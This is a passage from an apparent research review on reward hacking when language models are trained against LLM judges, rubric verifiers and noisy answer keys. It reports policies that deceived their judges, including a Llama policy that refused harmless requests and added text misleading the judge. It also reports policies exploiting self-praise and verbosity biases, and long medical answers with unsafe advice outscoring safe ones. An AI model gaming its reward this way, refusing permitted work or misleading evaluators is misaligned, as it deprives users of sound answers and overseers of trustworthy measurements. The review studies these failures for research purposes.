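Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and *p* is the share of them that could serve as answers to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, drifting further can't help. To test this, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained small Qwen3 proxies on them. The peak gain from best-of-*n* grew roughly in proportion to √(log *M*). If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fits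 nearly as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain, but √*M* fits much worse (0.803).

The theory of Aouad and colleagues also helps explain the decline. With their ideal proxy, which makes the best possible guess from its data, the gain levels off instead of falling. A falling curve would then mean that real proxies are too confident about unfamiliar answers. However, the study did not train any policies by reinforcement learning and had no human preferences to test against.

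Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a policy capable of actively manipulating its proxy reward. Their own models were too weak to do this, but by 2026 an 8-billion-parameter model could.

### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues used the same design with newer models. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to give the same marks as gpt-oss-120b. Some of these training judges gave a mark without reasoning first. The others, which had at most 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its marks, and were then trained by reinforcement learning to mark accurately. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which could all already follow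 instructions. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b marked each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The judges without reasoning led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose and then dropped. A larger judge delayed the drop and raised the peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the drop. KL penalties of four strengths didn't prevent it either, nor did giving the judge criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

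With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone who saw only these curves would have thought the training had worked.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests and added text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the answer was. The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win high marks. Liu and colleagues added warnings about this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

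They then tested two Llama policies on Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. One had trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and the other with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The baseline was Gemini-2.0-flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. These are the scores with style control:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
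| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise training judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training judge giving marks | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

A small model that had learned to deceive judges thus scored about as high as o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models of 2025. Without style control, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%. Style control lowered these scores by 8 and 11 points, but it adjusts only for length and formatting, not for answers that mislead the judge.

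The reasoning judges' effect seems to have come from imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies showed ordinary reward hacking. Judges that had learned from very short reasoning, about 43 tokens per verdict, also did worse than those that wrote nearly 1,000. Perhaps the judges copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, so a trick that worked on the training judge also worked on the reference judge. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

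### Whether a judge's test score predicts its worth in training

The fine-tuned judges differed little in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set of 738 examples. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference marks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | low |
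| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | low |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse, while one of the judges with the lowest agreement led to high reference marks from gpt-oss-120b. Agreement therefore failed to predict even the reference marks. The high marks also did not indicate good answers, at least for the Llama policy.

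But all six judges are within five points of each other. Before fine-tuning, the 14B judge had an agreement of only 41.7, which would have been a good reason not to use it. As usually expected, the pairwise judge with reasoning, which agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, also led to higher reference scores than the one without, which agreed on 90.0%. So a test set can probably weed out bad judges, but it may not help much in choosing among good ones.

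Benchmarks for reward models provide more evidence. RewardBench, the most widely used, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), accuracy had a weak positive correlation with the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. How accuracy was measured also considerably affected how well it predicted policy quality.

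Other results are more encouraging. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs in which style could mislead the reward model. It trained policies with four reward models, using the same data and settings, and the models that did better on the hard pairs produced policies whose scores fell less when the evaluation controlled for style. This comparison covers only four reward models and one kind of fault. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, whether that error is due to model size or the amount of training data. Their proxies all came from one model family and learned from the same judge, which may be why a test score was more informative there.

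*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by putting one good answer among three bad ones, and uses new prompts from real users for most of the benchmark. Scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-*n* sampling, but Malik and colleagues describe them only as a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. The difference makes sense because best-of-*n* picks among answers the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers that no benchmark contains.

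They also found that results can get much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. The highest-scoring reward model in their ranking, at 84.1, was built on Llama 3.1 8B. It may well be a poor choice for training a Qwen policy, and its benchmark score can't reflect this because the benchmark tests the reward model alone.

### When a second judge has the same weakness

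Checking a policy with a second judge is an obvious precaution. It exposed the flaws of the judges without reasoning but not those of the reasoning judges. However, the second judge, gpt-oss-120b, was not an independent check on the reasoning judges, because they had learned to imitate it.

GPT-4.1 provides a better test because it had no part in the training, it compared answers in pairs, and the benchmark's prompts came from a different source. Even so, it gave the Llama policies very high scores. It tended to treat demands that the pairwise-trained policy had inserted into its own answer as if the user had made them.

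The weakness varied across tasks and policies. The policy trained on single marks scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts, which is still suspiciously high for a model of its size. The Qwen policies did not reach comparable scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 also come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard v2 offers Gemini 2.5 as another default judge, but the researchers used only GPT-4.1, which they considered more reproducible. A judge from another developer might or might not have noticed the trick, but a more varied panel would have made it harder to fool every judge.

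In all these experiments the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained both at once in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their judge learns to distinguish example answers from the policy's answers, and the policy's only reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being an example. When the policy copies a superficial feature of the examples, the judge can no longer use that feature to tell them apart and has to find another difference.

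They tested this on multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions in code and working out chemical formulas. A program could check the answers to each task, but they used it only for evaluation. With a capable enough judge and long enough training, the policies did as well as policies trained directly on the program's results. On the coding task, this took a 32-billion-parameter judge and 4,000 training steps.

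An LLM judge can therefore work as the sole reward without the policy drifting into nonsense. The conditions were favourable, though, because the answers are numbers, expressions or formulas, which give the policy little room to persuade the judge. The method also needs a supply of good examples. Bou and colleagues also applied it to abstracts for grant proposals, and human scientists found the results harder to tell from real abstracts than those of leading models. This shows that the method can imitate grant abstracts well, but not that it can produce good research plans.

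### When one model labels the data and judges the result

A policy can also learn a judge's preferences before any benchmark is used. Developers often use a strong model to write training answers or choose the better answer in each pair, and the same model or a closely related one may later judge the benchmark. For example, GPT-4.1 helped label Olmo 3's preference pairs and is also a default judge for Arena-Hard v2.

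Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much this inflates scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. Each pair of students then competed on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and the models that had written the training answers served as judges. For each student, the researchers calculated

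excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, the score equals the gap between a student's win rates under the two judges. A score of 20%, for example, then means that a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

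The next table gives the results for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges. The students imitated written answers in every row but the last.

| Relation between the source of the training data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
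| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row comes closest to the way preference-optimisation papers use judges. Its 5.2% is an average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. If two students were equally good, changing the judge on Arena-Hard would therefore move the win rate by almost eight points. That is larger than the gain that decides many comparisons between training methods, although it is much smaller than the shift when the student imitates whole answers. The study did not measure leakage from reinforcement learning, where the policy is trained on many more of the judge's verdicts and can adapt to them.

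Much of what the students learn seems to be style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were mostly no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82% accuracy. Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

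The leakage score also cannot detect a bias that both judges share equally, because it measures only how far the judges differ. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero with both student models. Neither judge may have favoured its own student, or the two judges could have similar biases and overrate both students by the same amount. Human ratings of the same answers would distinguish between these cases, but the main experiments had none.

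## Using rubric benchmarks as the reward

A judge that gives one overall score can be swayed by anything in an answer. A rubric limits this by splitting the score into weighted criteria, so the judge only decides whether the answer meets each one. In training, researchers call this judge the verifier.

### From test to training

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by physicians. A response gains points for meeting some criteria, such as advising the user to see a doctor, and loses points for meeting others, such as making a false claim.

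According to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench and other early rubric benchmarks only tested models, and the Rubrics as Rewards method then used such criteria directly in training.

Physicians can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so developers have looked for cheaper ways to get rubrics. RubricHub is a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang and colleagues instead grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. A language model then picks the criteria that apply to each question.

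### Marking one answer by hand

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight of all criteria

HealthBench's rule subtracts points for undesirable behaviour and divides by the desirable points only. The same untrained model scores 0.212 under HealthBench's rule and 0.474 under the formula above, so scores from the two aren't comparable. The choice makes no difference for GRPO because, on any one prompt, one score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, and the advantage formula removes both the multiple and the constant.

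*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes part of a rubric for a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The table takes four criteria and their weights from that rubric. The other four criteria, their weights and both answers are invented.

The short answer tells the user to go to an emergency department now because the pain could come from internal bleeding or a spinal injury. It also lists signs that call for an ambulance. The long answer covers whiplash, scans and warning signs, and ends with a summary. But it recommends a doctor's appointment next week and wrongly claims that an abdomen without bruises can't be badly injured.

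| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Avoids giving one certain diagnosis | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after collisions | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Tells the user to get emergency care now (invented) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Describes likely scans and blood tests (invented) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
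| Ends with a clear summary (invented) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Contains no false medical claim (invented) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 35 | 48 |

The rewards are 35/64 = 0.55 for the short answer and 48/64 = 0.75 for the long one, so training would make the long one more likely. The long answer loses 16 points for the dangerous advice and the false claim but gains 29 from criteria that only check whether content is present. The real rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Those about recognising an emergency account for 59, so an answer could fail all of them and still score 0.75.

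### When the verifier accepts too much

Every mark in the example is correct, but a real verifier makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when a policy trains on those mistakes. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

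A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only as a check. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judges rather than the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated

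exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 200 and the whole panel rejects criteria that make up 130 of that weight, the rate is 65%. Criteria that only one or two judges reject don't count, which keeps the estimate conservative.

| Subject and verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria accepted against the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
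|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rates are much higher than the error rates before training, partly because they leave out criteria the verifier rejects. They also cover only what the policy had just gained, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of its total score was false. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount.

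HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided an outside check on the two medical runs. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but their published scores give 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

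The researchers also had language models sort all 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In 35%, the verifier treated something the answer had left unsaid as if it were there, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

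The flat rate under gpt-oss-120b is reassuring, with some reservations. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's errors rather than the verifier's. The runs also ended before step 500, perhaps too early to show the kind of deception that Liu and colleagues found against the same model, and Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one run per setting.

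### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect verifier would still have preferred the long answer about the car accident. To test whether this happens in practice, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b and from the untrained model. The three panel models judged each pair both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

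The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges weren't entirely neutral, since their instructions were to rate conciseness among other qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This may account for part of the 78.4%, but the answers did get longer, from about 2,100 characters on average to 5,800.

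The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to content that should be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Facts that a good answer should contain are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

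As the policy met more presence criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that they didn't test the cause by changing the rubrics.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench conversations, where the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of decided pairs. In HealthBench rubrics, 22.5% of the weight is for errors and unwanted content. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that training on such rubrics would have produced a better policy.

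### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no other judge, and found one they call the self-internalisation gap. They give the policy the rubric along with the question and let it write ten answers. Then they calculate how likely the policy would have been to write those same answers without the rubric:

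gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the average is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. A typical token is then e^(−0.30) = 0.74 times as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without being given the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

With the weak verifier, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened again, but the training reward did not reveal this. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, and the correlation between the gap and the panel score was at least 0.91. However, using the gap to choose a checkpoint had only a small practical benefit in these runs. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak verifier, the checkpoint with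 the highest training reward had a panel score between 0.45 and 1.81 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13 points below.

The gap also can't show what the rubric leaves out, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

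### Biases planted in the verifier

In Mahmoud's experiments, nobody knew in advance which mistakes the policy would exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this known by adding a bias of their own:

reward = rubric score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge set the bonus to 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, blessings, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers tried each feature on two training sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

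The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench never caught on. These are the results of training on HealthBench:

| Reward | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Bonus for certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
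| Bonus for self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage. Across only six runs, the policy tended to start exploiting a feature earlier if that feature was already common in good answers at the beginning of training, perhaps because it learned the feature along with the good answers.

Someone checking only an LLM-judged benchmark could easily have missed the damage. Training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5.

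The study supports Mahmoud's finding that a policy can turn a verifier's bias into worse answers, and here the cause is certain because the researchers added the bias themselves. It can't show how often real verifiers have biases this strong. The bonus was large, given that Wang and colleagues counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It found all six cases, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. The study didn't test a way to repair the problem.

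### Criteria that must hold together

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics from RubricHub and tested them on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the rubrics written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a small set of general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When the reward was the usual sum of criteria, the 4-billion-parameter policy's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one of these policies replied with 10,890 characters and failed both general criteria.

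The researchers attribute this to adding up the points, which lets easy criteria make up for missing the one that matters. They tested the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

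The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. An answer earns a group's weighted points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels those points if the answer does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose the hand-marked criteria form four groups:

- emergency: warning signs and emergency care (20 points)
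- causes: the accident, no certain diagnosis, whiplash and no false claim (30 points)
- tests: scans and blood tests (8 points)
- communication: the summary (6 points)

The short answer then earns only the emergency group's points, for a score of 20/64 = 0.31. The long answer earns the points for tests and communication, for a score of 14/64 = 0.22, so the safer, short answer scores higher even without a failure clause.

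The table gives averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, except for the untrained one:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with one added criterion about answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
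| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the criteria causes part of the harm. But adding a single criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, which supports Mahmoud's explanation that the rubrics leave out something important. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their method because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. That is fair for comparing methods, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about the cause.

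ProRubric recovered 38% of the loss and remained 17 points below the untrained model. It delayed the decline more than it prevented it. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under the ordinary sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Under ProRubric, it was 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. Points add up across groups, so extra material can still raise the score. When two LLM judges compared answers without a rubric, one usually preferred ProRubric's policy to the untrained model, and the other preferred the untrained model in 80% of decided pairs. No physician compared the policies' answers, although on an earlier set the main judge had agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other.

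Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a simpler method, leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at every training step so that the policy couldn't earn the same easy points each time. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference judge. In science, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 and then fell to about 46. With dropout, it peaked slightly higher and fell to about 53. In medicine, dropout barely changed the peak, so a team that stops training at the peak would gain little from it there.

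### What rubric training improves

Models have learned something even from flawed rubric rewards. In Mahmoud's study, both medical policies scored higher on HealthBench than the untrained model, by about 6 points out of 100 with the weak verifier and 10 with the strong one. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics and were not involved in writing the RubricHub rubrics used for training. But both sets mostly reward responses for including content, so HealthBench isn't a fully independent test of a policy that has learned to include more.

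Yang and colleagues report that models trained with the condensed criteria of *Health-SCORE* perform about as well as models trained with physicians' separate rubrics, at a much lower cost. Their tests include a medical benchmark from a different source, though it also uses rubrics.

Tests with an answer key provide cleaner evidence, and their results are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed science rubrics raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, from 41.1 to 44.7 for the smaller model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the larger one. However, GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and the smaller model's three runs ranged from 39.4 to 48.0. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on summed medical rubrics lowered the smaller model's score from 65.2 to 62.6, a loss that ProRubric avoided, and left the larger model's score almost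 unchanged.

Rubric rewards worked best in creative and practical writing. Two LLM judges without a rubric chose the trained policy's response over the untrained model's in at least 98% of decided pairs, and appropriateness rose instead of falling. The researchers don't know why writing is different.

Rubrics may also be safer for choosing training examples than for rewarding a policy. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on answers that each had the highest rubric score out of six. Its appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model imitated answers it hadn't written. It also did worse on the answer-key tests, losing 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.7 on MedQA.

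## Wrong answer keys and weak tests as reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy gets a reward of 1 if its final answer to a mathematics problem matches an answer key or its program passes a test suite, and 0 if not. This avoids one weakness of using a judge's opinion, since confident wording doesn't raise the reward. But answer keys contain mistakes, and test suites check only what their writers thought of. The policy learns from these faults as it would from a judge's errors.

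### Two kinds of error

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative) or reward a wrong one (a false positive). Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, for instance when the key has 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit it cites, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that only restated the key in another form.

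Software tests more often accept incorrect programs, because a few tests can't cover everything a program might do. LLM verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers, even when given the answer key. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

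### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose the verifier errs at random. Every right answer then has the same chance of earning the reward, called the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong answer has the same chance of earning it by mistake, the false-positive rate (FPR). If these rates are 0.9 and 0.3, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers 0.3. The gap between them is

J = TPR − FPR = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

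A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. If a share *p* of the policy's answers is right, the average reward is FPR + J × *p*, so a right answer beats the average by

TPR − (FPR + J × *p*) = J × (1 − *p*)

With a perfect verifier, a right answer would beat the average reward by 1 − *p*. The errors therefore reduce the push towards right answers to 60% of its full strength but don't change its direction. In the simplest account, the policy needs about 1.7 (1/0.6) times as many steps.

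GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so reward errors reduce the advantage of a right answer more on hard problems. If half the answers are right, that advantage falls from 1.00 to about 0.61. If only one in eight is right, it falls from 2.65 to about 1.08, because the wrongly rewarded answers also raise the standard deviation.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this theory and predicts that the policy learns when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Its experiments with Python programming broadly agree, but J alone doesn't determine the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with J = 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors rejected correct answers and at 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for training without errors. So random errors can also lower the final score when the number of steps is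 fixed.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose corrections of this kind. The standard one is

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.17 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.5. Right answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, the correction makes rewards vary more, and increasingly so as J shrinks. It also has to be applied after GRPO's advantage calculation, which would otherwise cancel it.

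### Errors that return with the task

All of this assumes that the verifier's errors are random and independent, but a wrong answer key causes the same error every time. If the key lists 12 where the right answer is 15, the verifier rejects 15 and rewards 12 whenever the problem comes up.

In a hypothetical set of ten programming tasks, the tests for three always accept the policy's usual wrong program, and the tests for a fourth reject every right program. The average acceptance rates are still 0.9 for right programs and 0.3 for wrong ones, so J still averages 0.6. But J is 1 on six tasks and 0 on the other four. The policy learns the six at full speed and gets no useful signal from the other four, however long it trains.

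Now suppose the task whose tests reject every right program is also one of the three whose tests accept the wrong one. The averages don't change, but J is −1 on that task, and training teaches the model to write the wrong program. An average error rate can't distinguish these cases from each other or from random error.

Other errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as a particular word. These can be more dangerous because the policy can put that word into its answers to every task.

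### How much error training tolerates

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, leaving a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, where the gap is zero, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. The difference between the models matters because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

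Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed the verdicts on whole groups of answers. Other papers cite the study as showing that training tolerates a 15% error rate. The current abstract reports a loss of at most one point at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses.

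The same study found less tolerance for other errors. Reversing 10% of single verdicts, instead of whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One reason may be that GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all marked right or all marked wrong. Reversing every verdict in such a group leaves it uniform, but reversing one creates a difference. When the researchers used real LLM verifiers, the best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

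In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang objected to earlier experiments with supposedly wrong answer keys. The keys in one widely cited dataset were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang found that eight of the 20 they checked were right. The checker had rejected them because some problems had several valid answers and because it sometimes failed to recognise an equivalent form.

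They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 look for matches, and they removed 16.4% of the data. That seems low compared with the earlier eight out of 20, but a final manual check of 100 of GPT-5's decisions found no errors.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. When every answer key was wrong, the policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys. On problems from the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower, respectively. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The comparison with correct keys matters most because Qwen2.5-Math models can improve on such tests even with random rewards.

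The policy earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones because the wrong keys contained mistakes it already tended to make. Training therefore reinforced those mistakes. The average drop in score across five tests rose from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

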